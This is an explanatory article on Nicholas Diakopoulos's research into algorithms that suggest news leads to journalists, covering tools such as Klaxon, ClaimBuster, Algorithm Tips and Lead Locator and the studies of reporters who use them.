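# Nicholas Diakopoulos's research on algorithms that suggest news stories to journalists

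## The first tools for finding stories with algorithms, 2009–2019

Computational news discovery is the use of software to point journalists towards possible stories before anyone has published them. The software scans court records, crime statistics, television transcripts or government web pages, and alerts a reporter when something fits a pattern. Nicholas Diakopoulos, a researcher in communication studies at Northwestern University in Illinois, has built such tools and interviewed the journalists who use them. He works more broadly in computational journalism, which applies computing to journalists' tasks in ways meant to respect their values.

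Such a tool produces leads, which are pieces of information that might become news stories after further reporting. If the lead is a jump in bicycle thefts in one city, for example, a reporter has to call the police, find people whose bicycles were stolen, and check that the jump does not come from a change in how officers record thefts. Many leads never become stories. Journalism scholars use the term "gatekeeping" for the process by which people, organisations and software decide what becomes news. Reporters' own biases, newsroom routines, owners, advertisers, governments and the surrounding culture all influence this process.

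Studies of algorithms as gatekeepers had mostly looked at the feeds and apps that bring finished articles to readers. Diakopoulos (2020), in *Computational News Discovery*, looked at an earlier stage, the use of algorithms to draw editors' and reporters' attention, before publication, to events or information that are "potentially newsworthy". This definition excludes programs that write articles or recommend them to the public. The software only has to find items that might be newsworthy, and a journalist decides the rest. In *Journalistic Data Mining*, a chapter of his book *Automating the News*, Diakopoulos (2019) uses the phrase "editorial orientation" to mean steering journalists' attention towards some items rather than others, not political leaning. He distinguishes it from editorial evaluation, which means judging whether a source or a claim is credible.

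To direct journalists' attention, a program needs some approximation of what they look for. This is usually based on news values, the qualities that make journalists choose a story, such as timeliness, conflict, surprise, closeness and the number of people affected. Newsworthiness is the overall judgement, made in a particular context, that a lead deserves coverage. A program can count the people an event affects, but whether the event deserves an article also depends on what the outlet covers, what its audience expects and what else happened that day.

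### The hope of cheaper watchdog reporting

The idea is about a decade older than the definition. In July 2009 James T. Hamilton, a professor of public policy at Duke University, and Fred Turner, a communication scholar at Stanford, ran a week-long workshop on how computing could help reporters hold institutions to account. They were concerned that the business model of newspapers was collapsing, and with it the incentive to pay the high fixed costs of such reporting. *Accountability Through Algorithm* (Hamilton and Turner, 2009) proposed, among other things, a dashboard for beat reporters. A reporter would set limits on how far a number could move before it might indicate a problem. The dashboard would then alert her to trends, anomalies, and mentions of particular people, organisations or places in the data.

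Developers later built most of this. The BBC's prototype Data Stringer let journalists write rules, such as one that triggers when a neighbourhood's crime rate rises substantially from the previous month. The Local News Engine searched court, housing and licensing records in several London boroughs for the names of newsworthy people, places and companies. Diakopoulos describes leads like these as an information subsidy, which is material from outside, such as a press release, that makes it easier for journalists to find or report a story.

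Hamilton examined the economics of investigative reporting in *Democracy's Detectives* (2016). In an interview about the book with the American Press Institute, he estimated that each dollar spent on one North Carolina newspaper's series on probation produced a net benefit to society of $287 in the first year. His figure for a Washington Post series on police shootings was $143. Nearly all of that benefit goes to people who never bought the paper, so publishers produce less of this reporting than would be best for society. Tools that help journalists discover stories could narrow the gap by lowering the cost of reporting. The ratios come from investigations that changed policy, however, so they don't show what the average investigation returns. The savings also depend on how much of the cost comes from finding the story. Newspaper investigations in the prize competitions that Hamilton studied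 took six months on average, and an alert shortens only the first part of that. Hamilton and Turner had written that such tools would "supplement rather than substitute for" reporters, and that some of the hunches would prove wrong.

### Three ways to set off an alert

The tools that followed differ most in what triggers them, and therefore in who decides what counts as interesting.

Klaxon has the simplest trigger, a change to a web page. The Marshall Project (2016), a non-profit newsroom that covers criminal justice in the United States, released it free of charge, at first for journalists who write code. A user marks a page, or only part of a page, as MuckRock's *Klaxon Cloud* explains, and gets an email or a chat message when the text changes. The Marshall Project's *Our New Tool Helps Journalists Find News Tips on the Web* (2017) gives the example of a policy statement on the White House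 site that wrongly claimed murders in Washington had risen by 50 percent. A few days later somebody quietly added "over the past four years", and Klaxon's users at the Marshall Project knew of the correction before other newsrooms did. Klaxon does not judge whether a change is newsworthy and sends the same alert for a corrected comma as for a reversed policy. The editorial judgement therefore lies almost entirely in the monitoring scope, the set of sources, search terms and names that a tool watches. The Marshall Project's scope included the prison departments and supreme courts of all fifty states.

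Newsworthy, from the Swedish data-journalism agency Journalism++ Stockholm, looks for statistical anomalies in public data. Its prototype, Marple, analysed monthly crime figures. Finnäs (2016) reported in *Journalism++ Stockholm gets Google funding to develop automated news service* that Marple had found a wave of bicycle thefts in Gothenburg and a record number of narcotics offences in the small town of Sollefteå. The later service used Bayesian statistical models and text generation to produce hundreds of local leads a month, according to Journalism++'s *Newsworthy* (2017). Each lead combines a few sentences on the anomaly with a chart and a link to the data, so that a reporter can check it.

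The project's developers have to define what counts as a surprise, and the definition varies by subject. They treat peaks as more interesting in crime data and trends as more interesting in unemployment data. When a pattern repeats month after month, they wait at least three months before sending it out again. Jens Finnäs, who ran the project, gave Diakopoulos an estimate that between 10 and 50 percent of leads ended in some kind of published story. The share varied with the topic, the season and whether a local journalist had time.

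ClaimBuster, a system from the University of Texas at Arlington, picks out claims worth fact-checking, and it learned what to pick from examples. Hassan, Arslan and colleagues, in *Toward Automated Fact-Checking* (2017), sorted sentences into three groups. "But I think it's time to talk about the future" contains no factual claim. "Next Tuesday is Election day" contains one that nobody needs to check. "He voted against the first Gulf War" is a claim that the public would want checked. Their material was 20,788 sentences of five words or more that candidates had spoken in American presidential debates between 1960 and 2012. Paid participants, mostly students, professors and journalists, labelled them. A statistical model then learned to tell check-worthy sentences from the other two groups, and for a new sentence *x* it computes

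score(*x*) = P(*x* is check-worthy),

a probability between 0 and 1 by which the system ranks everything a speaker says.

A team at Duke University ran CNN transcripts through ClaimBuster every day and emailed the top claims to fact-checkers as a tip sheet. Diakopoulos describes one success in his Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) article *An algorithmic nose for news* (2018). In January 2018, an alert flagged an Israeli official's statement on CNN about Palestinian payments to terrorists and their families. Glenn Kessler of the Washington Post began his research then, so when Benjamin Netanyahu made a similar claim in a speech in March, Kessler needed only about another week to publish a long fact-check. Overall, though, fifteen leads a day produced only about one additional fact-check a month at the Post.

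A definition of news learned from data can be biased without anyone intending it. ClaimBuster gives heavy weight to numbers. When its developers compared its choices with those of human fact-checkers at CNN and PolitiFact, it had picked more claims about the economy and fewer about social issues. It also found fewer check-worthy claims in Donald Trump's 2016 debate remarks than in Hillary Clinton's, which Diakopoulos suggests may reflect Trump's manner of speaking. A newsroom that relied on the tip sheet alone could check politicians with some speaking styles more than others.

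In the CJR article, Diakopoulos describes two ways to define news for an algorithm. Developers can write an explicit rule, such as sending an alert whenever there is an outlier, or journalists can tag documents as newsworthy or not and let a program learn from the tags. He doubts that either method will produce a single definition that works for every topic and newsroom.

### Algorithm Tips and the search for government algorithms

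Diakopoulos's own tool was for algorithmic accountability reporting, a beat that barely existed. Its reporters investigate how algorithms are used to make decisions about people and where they go wrong. The best-known example is ProPublica's 2016 series on software that predicts which defendants will reoffend. A reporter who wanted to investigate another agency's algorithm first had to learn that the agency had one, and no list existed. In *Algorithm Tips* (2017), Daniel Trielli of Northwestern, Jennifer Stark of the University of Maryland and Diakopoulos set out to compile a public, searchable database of leads about algorithms in the US government.

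The team assumed that agencies mention their algorithms somewhere in documents on their own websites. But an official who runs a scoring system may never call it an algorithm, so the team used brainstorming and thesauri to draw up 61 search terms, many of them close variants such as "rating formula", "ranking method" and "scoring matrix". They searched Google for each exact phrase, limiting the results to .gov addresses. The first results were full of research papers with the same terms in their descriptions of methods. Most of these papers were on the website of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, so the team excluded that site.

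The searches, which ran from 4 to 9 November 2016, returned 5,337 links. The team set aside 2,429 from state and local governments and opened the remaining 2,908 by hand to check whether each had information about an algorithm that the federal government used or endorsed. They defined an algorithm broadly, as any set of rules that turns input data into a decision, recommendation or score, so a paper flowchart counted. Only 228 of the links they opened (about 8%) met the criteria. Several of these pointed to the same system, so the database held 159 algorithms. They included the score that determines whether an area has a shortage of health professionals and a model for catching fraudulent Medicare payments.

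At this stage, the team turned news values into questions for a human reader. From a published list of fifteen values, they chose five that seemed to suit algorithms: bad news, conflict, surprise, the power elite and magnitude. A single yes was enough for inclusion. This was a low bar, since one question was whether the algorithm could have a negative impact if used inappropriately, which is probably true of almost any government scoring system. The questions also changed the meaning of some values. "The power elite" normally covers stories about powerful people and institutions, but the nearest question on the list was whether an algorithm privileges or harms a specific group.

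The team then revised the vocabulary by looking for terms they had missed. They extracted every pair of adjacent words from the documents that described newsworthy algorithms. This gave 94,189 pairs, and the most common were useless ("http www", "long term"). All three authors rated the 200 most frequent pairs from 1, strongly specific to algorithms, to 3, not specific. They kept pairs with an average of 1.3 or lower, which meant that at least two raters had given a 1 and the third no worse than a 2. This left fifteen terms, including "assessment tool", "overall score" and "risk assessment". Searches for these terms produced 1,111 new federal links, but the team left them for later evaluation, so the 2017 paper doesn't show how many more algorithms the new terms found.

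The second step removed terms that only duplicated the work of others. The measure was recall:

recall of a set of terms = algorithms found by at least one term in the set ÷ algorithms found by all 61 terms together.

A program started with no terms and repeatedly added the one that raised recall most, until recall reached 1. Nine terms were left over, including "computing" and "automatic score", and dropping them would have saved the team from reading 327 links. Each of the 52 terms the program kept must have found at least one algorithm that the terms chosen before it had missed, which is good evidence of how scattered the official vocabulary is. The list could still be incomplete, because recall was measured only against algorithms that at least one term had found.

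Diakopoulos, Trielli and Lee (2021), in *Towards Understanding and Supporting Journalistic Practices Using Semi-Automated News Discovery Tools*, say that the list grew from 61 terms to 67, and the earlier figures agree: 61 plus 15 minus 9. Both papers use "risk assessment" to illustrate how agencies name their algorithms, yet the phrase was missing from the original 61 and entered only through the word pairs. As a query it reads:

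`"risk assessment" site:.gov -site:.nih.gov`

The quotation marks limit results to the exact phrase, the middle part limits them to .gov addresses, and the minus sign excludes the NIH. The query would find a state prison department's manual for a scorecard that predicts reoffending, but also an environmental agency's irrelevant report on the dangers of a solvent. It would miss the scorecard if the department called it a "screening instrument". It would also miss a contractor's brochure on a company website, a county whose site does not end in .gov, and any algorithm that the NIH runs. The team excluded the NIH as a practical tradeoff, but kept other sites where one might expect research papers, such as that of the National Science Foundation, because they made up only about 1 percent of documents.

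The later version of the tool ran its searches automatically once a week, pausing for a minute or two between queries to limit the load on Google's servers. It kept at most 100 results per term, so for a phrase as common as "risk assessment", Google's ranking partly determined which documents journalists and researchers would see. The program also discarded any web address it had already collected. It would therefore produce no new lead if an agency rewrote the rules of its algorithm on one of those pages, the kind of change the Marshall Project had built Klaxon to detect.

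## The 2020 interview study of journalists who use automated leads

Between early 2017 and late 2018, as the first tools were coming into use, Diakopoulos interviewed 18 people who had built them or received their leads as journalists. Four had created tools, seven had used them and seven had done both. He spoke to them by phone or Skype, and the median interview lasted about 50 minutes. He published his analysis in *Computational News Discovery*, the 2020 article in which he defined the term.

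Diakopoulos chose interviewees to cover a range of systems, then asked them to suggest others. Some worked with Newsworthy, Klaxon or Duke's tip sheets for fact-checkers, and some with internal projects at news outlets. Others used RADAR, a British service that supplies local papers with nearly finished data stories, or the claim-finding software of two fact-checking organisations, Full Fact in Britain and Chequeado in Argentina. He had interviewed most of them for his reporting on automation in the news industry, and later obtained ethics approval to reuse the material.

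A sample like this can show what kinds of problems come up and how people explain them, but not how common the problems are. Eleven of the 18 interviewees had built a tool, which gave them a reason to think well of it. Journalists who had tried a tool once and given up were probably harder to find. Diakopoulos also relied on what people told him and did not watch them work.

### Leads compete for reporters' time

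Diakopoulos's interviewees agreed that people have to evaluate the leads, whether a lead is a changed web page or the top item in an elaborate ranking. The reporting that followed took from a few hours to a week. A local paper might need only a few calls to add local voices to a RADAR story. At one radio station, one or two people spent a week on a Newsworthy lead.

The software produces more leads but does not provide more people to do this work. Diakopoulos concludes that the tools "do not grow the attention budget" of a newsroom, and that each lead competes with every other channel that journalists monitor. A user in a newsroom of about 20 people said there was too much information to handle. In another case, collaborators left a set of leads unread for months before one of the leads yielded a story. The tools saved time mainly in exhaustive investigations, where software could discard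 documents that reporters would otherwise have to read. In other work, the tools could divert journalists' attention in the hope of a story that nobody would have found otherwise.

This weakens the argument that automated leads are a subsidy. The Duke tip sheets provided fifteen leads a day, or about 300 in a month of working days, and produced about one additional fact-check a month at the Washington Post. A fact-checker who gave each lead one minute would spend roughly five hours finding that one claim. Preparing the fact-check would then take a day or two, by one interviewee's estimate. So the tip sheets save her time only if she would otherwise need more than five hours to find an equally good claim, and they don't shorten the preparation, which takes longer than the search.

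Journalists may spend any time a tool saves on more monitoring. *Towards Automated Factchecking* (Konstantinovskiy, Price and colleagues, 2018) describes Full Fact's software for live television, which bolds checkable sentences so that fact-checkers can skim a transcript. Some fact-checkers began to skim transcripts outside their own subjects, which they had never had time to read. Full Fact also kept people watching whole programmes or reading whole transcripts so as not to miss anything, and it still describes the search for the right claims as labour-intensive.

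### What decides whether a lead gets attention

Much depends on how long a reporter is willing to spend checking leads. Interviewees gave more time to leads that matched an angle they were already pursuing, or when an anecdote had already persuaded them that there was a story. An investigative reporter might go through every lead, while others were content with a quick screen that turned up a few good ones. Too many false alarms made reporters less willing to check them.

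Journalists' use of the leads also depended on how much other news there was. One RADAR user said that the service "showed its worth over Christmas", when there was less. A fact-checker had largely stopped using the tip sheets because election campaigns and the Trump administration were already supplying plenty of claims to check. Diakopoulos suggests that tools could adjust the number and timing of leads to the pace of the news. A tool that did this might hold back an important lead in a busy week.

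Users can also save attention by monitoring less material, as Klaxon's users do when they mark part of a page. Several fact-checkers wanted to filter out claims by pundits and other journalists because they had no interest in checking them, though they recognised that other outlets might. Chequeado instead monitored at least one outlet from each of Argentina's administrative units. Monitoring more outlets gives fact-checkers more leads to read, but also a chance to notice a claim that appeared only in a provincial paper.

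An email with a handful of leads implies that each deserves a look, whereas a ranked list suggests how relevant each one is and lets the reader stop anywhere. Chequeado's list showed each claim with its surrounding paragraph and a link to the source. Users who scrolled far enough reached less checkable sentences, which the developers included on purpose because feedback on them helped train the model. One person who built and used a tool was fairly optimistic about generating useful leads but fairly pessimistic about explaining them to reporters. Diakopoulos compares a good lead to a pitch, which tells an editor what the story is, why it matters and who the sources are.

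### How editorial values enter the software

Developers in the study used both explicit rules and trained models. One rule, in a system for monitoring arrests, ranked people by bail amount to put the most serious cases at the top. An editor can read such a rule and object to it, perhaps because bail also depends on the judge.

When a model is trained on examples, the examples determine what counts as news, and nobody has to write a definition. Spangher, Ferrara and colleagues (2023), in *Tracking the Newsworthiness of Public Documents*, linked San Francisco Chronicle articles to local policy documents and meetings, and trained models to predict which policies the newspaper would cover. Such data do not distinguish a policy the newspaper missed for lack of staff from one its editors found dull. *NewsHomepages* (2025) made use of this dependence on examples by training models on the homepages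 of different outlets, then having each model sort the same list of San Francisco policies by its outlet's preferences.

Records of past choices can also be contradictory. The developers of ClaimRank, another claim-finding system, used the claims that nine organisations had picked out of a political debate. Konstantinovskiy and colleagues point out that an organisation might mark a claim once and ignore its repetitions, so the same claim entered the data as both worth checking and not worth checking. According to *Checkworthiness in Automatic Claim Detection Models* (2020), the training data is inconsistent because fact-checking organisations share no definition of what is worth checking.

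Full Fact tried to limit its software to identifying checkable claims and left people to decide which were worth checking, partly because a claim's importance can change. Claims about the European Union, for example, mattered much more in Britain after the 2016 referendum. Eighty volunteers sorted sentences from political television programmes into seven categories, including quantities, predictions, laws and personal experience, which the team then reduced to "claim" and "not a claim". The resulting model found 80 percent of the claims, and 88 percent of the sentences it flagged were claims.

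The "claim" group still reflected some editorial judgement. The team left out quotations, voting records and statements about opinion polls, partly because volunteers disagreed about where that category ended and partly because Full Fact seldom wrote about them. Predictions counted as claims in 2018, but Full Fact now removes them as impossible to verify. The software now also scores claims for "checkworthiness", according to Full Fact's *How AI can help fact checkers* (2025). Nyariki (2025), in *The UK’s fact-checkers are sending their AI to help Americans cover elections*, describes an optional ranking by likely harm, which combines how wrong a claim is, how believable it sounds and how likely people are to act on it. Fact-checkers still choose what to investigate, but from a list that a model has already ordered by estimated importance.

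### Lead Locator and the arithmetic of newsworthiness

Diakopoulos had to turn news values into numbers himself in autumn 2019, during a sabbatical at The Washington Post, which was setting up a computational journalism lab for the 2020 elections. The Post's engineering director, Jeremy Bowers, wanted reporters looking for a particular kind of county in Iowa to know which one to visit, according to Nieman Lab's *How to cover 11,250 elections at once* (2019). The tool they built, Lead Locator, ranks counties by how interesting they might be to a politics reporter. The Post announced in February 2020 that its journalists had access to it, according to Media Confidential's *WaPo Unveils New Data-Driven Strategy For 2020 Coverage* (2020).

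The news leads were based on a commercial file of about 190 million registered voters, with 650 columns of information on them, from voting history to magazine subscriptions. The vendor had estimated some columns with statistical models it did not explain, and suggested an accuracy of "85% or better" for some of these. In *Generating Location-Based News Leads for National Politics Reporting*, Diakopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2020) therefore recommend using the file only to generate hypotheses.

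They turned three news values into scores. For novelty they used the z-score, which measures how far a county lies from the average:

z = (county's value − average of all counties) ÷ standard deviation.

Suppose turnout averages 60 percent across a state's counties, with a standard deviation of 5 points. A county with 70 percent turnout has a z-score of 2, and one with 50 percent has a z-score of −2. The program ignored the sign when it ranked counties, so these two would be equally novel. It used the sign only to choose between "higher" and "lower" in the text. Political relevance depended on the margin between the two main parties, recent shifts in that margin, whether the county had switched sides between 2012 and 2018, and whether it overlapped a congressional district with an open seat. Magnitude was the county's population.

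The program multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results:

final score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ,

where each *s* is one of the scores and each *w* its weight. The developers set the weights in a configuration file for each tip sheet. They could steer the rankings towards patterns they thought interesting, and another editor could dispute their choices. Reporters could search and browse the results but could not change the weights themselves.

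Any such formula leaves out some kinds of news. *Modeling "Newsworthiness" for Lead-Generation Across Corpora* (2021) criticises systems such as Newsworthy for treating newsworthiness as deviation from the mean, and the criticism also applies to Lead Locator's z-scores. A reporter might want to visit the county whose voters most resemble the whole state, but its novelty score would be close to zero. The developers had sketched two other ways a county could be novel: it could break a known pattern, for example by having high political engagement but few campaign donations, or it could differ sharply from its neighbours. They had built neither when they wrote their paper. Reporters had also said they wanted places without major recent coverage, which none of the scores measured.

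Eight journalists tried Lead Locator during development and thought aloud as they read the tip sheets. Their comments led the team to give more weight to a county's size and to let users see every county in a state as well as the top leads. The team planned to count the stories the tool contributed to, but had no results to report. Milman (2021), in *How The Washington Post Created Tools to Cover Elections in 2020*, credits the tool with new coverage of counties that reporters might have ignored, but gives no figures or examples. She also describes its sentences as fact-checked and usable in a story, although the developers had been much less confident in the voter file.

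### When journalists trust a lead

The people Diakopoulos interviewed treated leads as starting points that needed checking, and links to the source material made checking easier. One creator said most reporters who acted on his team's leads looked at the data themselves. Fact-checkers went back to the transcript to see the context and confirm who had spoken. They also compared the transcript with the recording, because transcripts contain errors.

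Journalists also wanted to know how the software produced a lead, especially if a story would depend on it. One interviewee who had both built and used such tools said he would need to understand somebody else's software in fairly specific detail before making it central to a story. For a lead that only prompts a phone call, a link to the data may be enough.

Accurate data can still mislead without local context. One RADAR user trusted the figures but would discuss with colleagues whether readers needed more background. Journalists also needed local context to judge news value. A Newsworthy user passed over a lead about an unusually hot August because the newsroom had already covered that summer's drought.

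Confidence in the supplier also mattered. One Newsworthy user considered it as important as confidence in the lead itself, and another interviewee said that many newsrooms are suspicious of journalism produced elsewhere. Diakopoulos suggests that newsrooms may adopt tools more readily if they build them in-house. Some doubts about accuracy could remain, since Lead Locator was built in-house but depended on a vendor's unexplained estimates. Trust alone also does not make a lead valuable. The user who had stressed confidence in the supplier complained that competitors received the same leads, so the user's station could compete only on speed.

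### How leads could tilt coverage

Diakopoulos argues that automated leads could bias coverage because some news values are easier to program than others. Developers are more likely to build measures of the easy ones, so reporters receive more leads of those kinds. Reporters have limited time, so these leads may displace other stories. Coverage could then shift towards stories the software can detect and away from those that nobody can express in code.

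Some evidence supports the early steps. Lead Locator's developers built the simplest of their three versions of novelty first. When Konstantinovskiy and colleagues trained a model to sort sentences into all seven of Full Fact's categories, it correctly labelled 79 percent of those about quantities, 13 percent of those about correlation or causes, and 4 percent of those about laws, or about three out of 78. The last two categories had few examples, which may explain part of the gap. Full Fact's working system only separated claims from other sentences, so these figures do not show how many claims about laws it missed. ClaimBuster's bias toward economic claims over social ones is more direct evidence that a tool can skew the supply of leads.

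The effect on published coverage is an inference, because Diakopoulos did not compare what newsrooms published before and after they adopted a tool. Some fact-checkers told him they worried about bias in their leads and kept track of the claims they checked as a precaution, but their accounts do not establish that coverage shifted. One additional fact-check a month could hardly have biased the Post's coverage much.

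Journalists' unaided choices are not a neutral baseline either. Fact-checkers check the claims they consider worth checking, not a random sample, as *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) points out. A tool might even widen coverage by sending reporters to a county they would otherwise have overlooked. But a flawed definition in software can reach many newsrooms at once. More than 40 organisations in 30 countries use Full Fact's tools, for example. *Incorporation of Journalistic Approaches Into Algorithm Design* (Bastian, Trilling and Makhortykh, 2026) adds that discovery tools often affect gatekeeping in ways they don't make clear, and that individual journalists have little influence over the design unless their employers set up ways to give feedback.

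Diakopoulos proposes that journalists should be able to configure the criteria. A reporter could, for example, move conflicts between powerful people to the top of the list. Liu, Gwizdka and Lease tested a similar idea in *Exploring Multidimensional Checkworthiness* (2024). Sixteen professional fact-checkers used sliders to set how strongly a ranking favoured claims that were verifiable, likely false, likely harmful or of public interest. They found it easier to work with several criteria than with a single score, and some said that the control made the tool more transparent and trustworthy. But they were not significantly more satisfied with the claims they chose.

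The test also showed that editorial priorities are hard to express as settings. Participants rated the importance of public interest at 4.5 out of 5 but gave its slider an average weight of only 0.39, compared with 0.77 for verifiability. All the claims concerned COVID-19, so they may have differed little in public interest. Most of the fact-checkers who described a fixed order put verifiability first, but three from India put harm first, and a British participant said his answer would change from day to day. When Liu and colleagues let people describe their own criteria to a language model, several struggled to word them.

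Configuration could also introduce a new bias, since reporters may set the tool to find more of what they already cover. Diakopoulos therefore suggests that editors track the mix of leads and how reporters' settings affect it, and perhaps limit those settings. Editors would first have to decide what mix they want. One outlet tried each week to balance its checks between the government and the opposition, but equal numbers would give a distorted picture if one side made many more false claims. Limits on settings could keep reporters from narrowing the search too far, but could also hinder a specialist who needs a narrow search. Diakopoulos did not test either safeguard in the interview study, and both would take editors' time.

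## The 2021 field test of Algorithm Tips

In a study published in October 2021, Diakopoulos and colleagues gave eight professional journalists a new version of Algorithm Tips to use for eight weeks and interviewed them afterwards. Algorithm Tips had grown from a database into a service that emailed journalists new leads about government algorithms. Diakopoulos's earlier interview study had relied on people's recollections of many different tools.

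The team had three design goals, drawn largely from the interview study. The tool should take up little of journalists' limited attention, let them make a first check of a lead, and help them judge whether it was newsworthy. These goals can conflict, because every date, link or rating that helps journalists check or judge a lead also adds to what they have to read. The team designed the tool for investigative reporters, who work over long periods and don't need to see every possible lead, so it could miss many algorithms and still be useful as long as enough of the leads it sent were good.

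### How a document became a lead

Suppose a state court agency posts a manual for scoring the risk that defendants will miss their trials. The program finds it one weekend through the search term "risk assessment". It records the date and looks up the web address in a list of government domains to identify the agency and its level of government. It also extracts names from the text and keeps the five people and five organisations that appear most often.

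A statistical model then gives the manual a relevance score between 0 and 1, based on how likely it is to concern algorithmic decision-making. The team trained this model on 527 hand-labelled documents, 223 relevant and 304 not. They collected the documents on three dates between 2016 and 2019 so that the model would cope better with changes in the material over time. The model uses only words and short phrases, with more weight on those that are rare across the collection. The score reflects a document's topic and not its news value, so a document about a dull algorithm can score as high as one about a scandalous algorithm.

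To choose among four kinds of model, the team used precision at k, the share of the top k ranked items that are relevant. The best one, a logistic regression, had a precision at 25 of 0.6. The gain over picking documents at random is:

relevant documents in 25 random picks = 25 × 223/527 ≈ 10.58

relevant documents in the top 25 = 25 × 0.6 = 15

gain = 15 ÷ 10.58 ≈ 1.42, or about 42% more.

The team preferred precision to completeness because the reviewer had a fixed number of hours. A measure of completeness would have counted relevant documents far down the list, which nobody had time to open. By the same figures, a reviewer who picked documents at random would need to read about 35 to find 15 relevant ones, ten more than with the ranking.

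The gain may have differed in weekly use. Precision usually falls when relevant documents are rarer. In the labelled sample, 42% of the documents were relevant, but only about 8% of the federal links in the 2016 search met that study's criteria. *Cataloging Algorithmic Decision Making in the U.S. Government* (Lee, Sinchai and colleagues, 2022) analysed the 716 entries that Algorithm Tips published between 12 June 2020 and 18 December 2021, about nine a week. If the reviewer read 40 documents a week throughout, as she did during the trial, fewer than one in four became a lead. This comparison is rough because her workload may have changed after the trial.

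The reviewer was a third-year journalism student who spent about ten hours a week on the task. A graduate student with ten years' experience as a journalist spent another two hours overseeing her work. Her 40 documents were about 5% of those the program collected. She took 25 from the federal ranking, five from the state and regional ranking, five from the local ranking and five at random. To be reviewed, the court manual would therefore have to score near the top of that week's state documents or be picked at random.

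If the manual reached her, the student checked that it described an algorithm. She removed irrelevant names, such as those of a report's authors, and mistakes, such as "PPE" (personal protective equipment) listed as an organisation. She then assigned the manual to one of 32 policy areas and wrote a title and a summary of one or two sentences without jargon.

The team then collected crowd ratings, which are scores from online workers who are not journalists. For each document, the team hired five workers in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and paid each $0.50. The workers saw the title, the summary and the name of the agency, and could open the original document. They rated how far they agreed with four statements: that the algorithm could have negative effects on society, that it could affect a substantial number of people, that it could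 be controversial, and that it was surprising or unusual. They also gave reasons for their ratings. Because most of what they saw was the student's summary, her choice of words could affect the scores.

Diakopoulos and colleagues describe the scale as running from 1 for "completely agree" to 5 for "completely disagree", so a low average should indicate a newsworthy algorithm. But the journalists in the trial treated high scores as a sign of newsworthiness. One looked at the workers' comments whenever the score for controversy was above four, and another gave leads with very high scores a second look. Perhaps the published description reverses the two ends of the scale, or the website flipped the numbers before displaying them. If neither happened, these journalists were picking out the leads that the workers found least newsworthy.

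Software, student and crowd each supplied information on some news values, and the journalist made the final judgement on all of them:

| News value | What the lead offered | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Timeliness | Dates when the program found the document and when the lead appeared | Software |
| Closeness | Agency and level of government | Software |
| Power elite | People and organisations named most often | Software, corrected by the student |
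| Relevance to the topic | Removal of irrelevant documents | Software, then the student |
| Bad news | Average rating for negative effects on society | Crowd |
| Magnitude | Average rating for the number of people affected | Crowd |
| Conflict | Average rating for potential controversy | Crowd |
| Surprise | Average rating for unexpectedness | Crowd |
| Connection to current events | Nothing specific | Journalist |
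| Fit with the outlet's own agenda | Nothing specific | Journalist |

The finished lead appeared on a web page that listed the newest leads first. The lead included a link to the manual, a saved copy in case the agency took the manual down, and the search that found it. Journalists could search the leads, filter them by date or source, flag some for later, and set up email alerts. To save journalists' attention, the alert contained only the number of new leads and a link to them. It arrived about ten days after the program found the document, a delay that is too long for breaking news but matters less in an investigation that takes months.

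### Eight journalists and eight weeks

The trial ran from 29 June to 22 August. The year must have been 2020, since many of the leads concerned COVID-19 and the team submitted its paper the following January. The participants included data journalists, two investigative reporters and a news applications developer. Their employers ranged from a local newspaper to international news agencies. Each participant had a 15-minute introduction, set up at least one alert, and then used the tool as much or as little as they liked. The closing interviews lasted a median of 38 minutes.

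All eight participants were already interested in government algorithms. The team recruited them at trade conferences, on Twitter, and from among people who had filled in a contact form on the Algorithm Tips site. The original site had attracted almost 1,000 visitors a month, according to *Data & Computational Journalism*, a page about projects at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. The participants could judge the leads expertly, but their interest is weak evidence that a reporter on another beat would open the emails. They also gave their opinions of the tool to the people who had built it.

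### Starting points and background reading

Like the journalists in the interview study, the participants overwhelmingly treated the leads as starting points. One compared Algorithm Tips to Twitter, as a stream of potential stories. Another said it could help reporters discover algorithms they had never heard of and follow up on suspicions they did not know how to pursue.

Participants liked having a direct link to the government document, but it did not always tell them enough. An investigative reporter wanted to know when the agency had published a document, because the lead showed only when the program had found it. A document that was new to the program could be years old, so that date did not show whether a lead was timely. Another participant could not tell whether a PDF belonged to a new initiative or an old research project, and gave up on some leads because the documents were too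 long to evaluate.

Leads that were not worth a story on their own could still inform reporters, a benefit not measured by counting published stories. Several participants said that reading through the list had taught them how widely governments use algorithms, and one found it helpful to see how other levels of government approached the same problems.

Participants distinguished between whether the public should know about an algorithm and whether their own outlet should cover it. One freelancer thought the many COVID-19 leads were newsworthy but not the kind of thing they would write about. Another participant found a lead about a possible system in California more attractive because the state's public records are fairly good. None of the crowd's four questions covered how easy a story would be to report.

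Most participants wanted more leads on their own subjects, and some were disappointed when a search for a particular topic found nothing. Several had no time to start an investigation during the trial. One said they would have returned to the leads to request records if they had been at that stage of a story.

### Crowd ratings as a filter and a second opinion

Participants used the crowd ratings in different ways. One used them as a filter, looking for controversy scores above four. Another judged each lead before checking the scores, and returned to a lead that had seemed dull if the crowd had rated it highly. A third always looked at the ratings but was not sure how often the ratings matched their own view, and a fourth relied more on their own judgement.

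With only five raters, a single rating can decide whether a lead passes a fixed threshold. If all five workers give a 4, the average is 4.0 and the lead does not pass a filter for scores above four, but it passes if one of them gives a 5 instead, which raises the average to 4.2. The team did not calculate how far workers agreed with one another, because they considered the question subjective and wanted a range of views. An average can also hide disagreement, which might itself be a sign of controversy. Ratings of 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5 average 3, the same as five ratings of 3. Journalists could see the individual ratings only by clicking on the score.

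The score for the number of people affected was as much a matter of opinion as the others, since the workers only said how strongly they agreed that the number could be substantial. Some participants still gave it more weight because it seemed more like a measurement.

Most participants found the written reasons of little use. One said the reasons mostly repeated the ratings. Another relied heavily on the ratings in the first session, then decided that the workers were not thinking deeply and that their explanations added nothing. The reasons may be more informative when many are analyzed together. *Crowdsourcing Impacts*, a 2022 study of workers' explanations for ratings of US government algorithms, used a statistical model to group the explanations by topic. The topics included areas of society that an algorithm might affect and concerns such as privacy and bias. This grouping could help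 someone survey hundreds of algorithms, but it would be less useful to a reporter with one lead, who has only five short comments to read.

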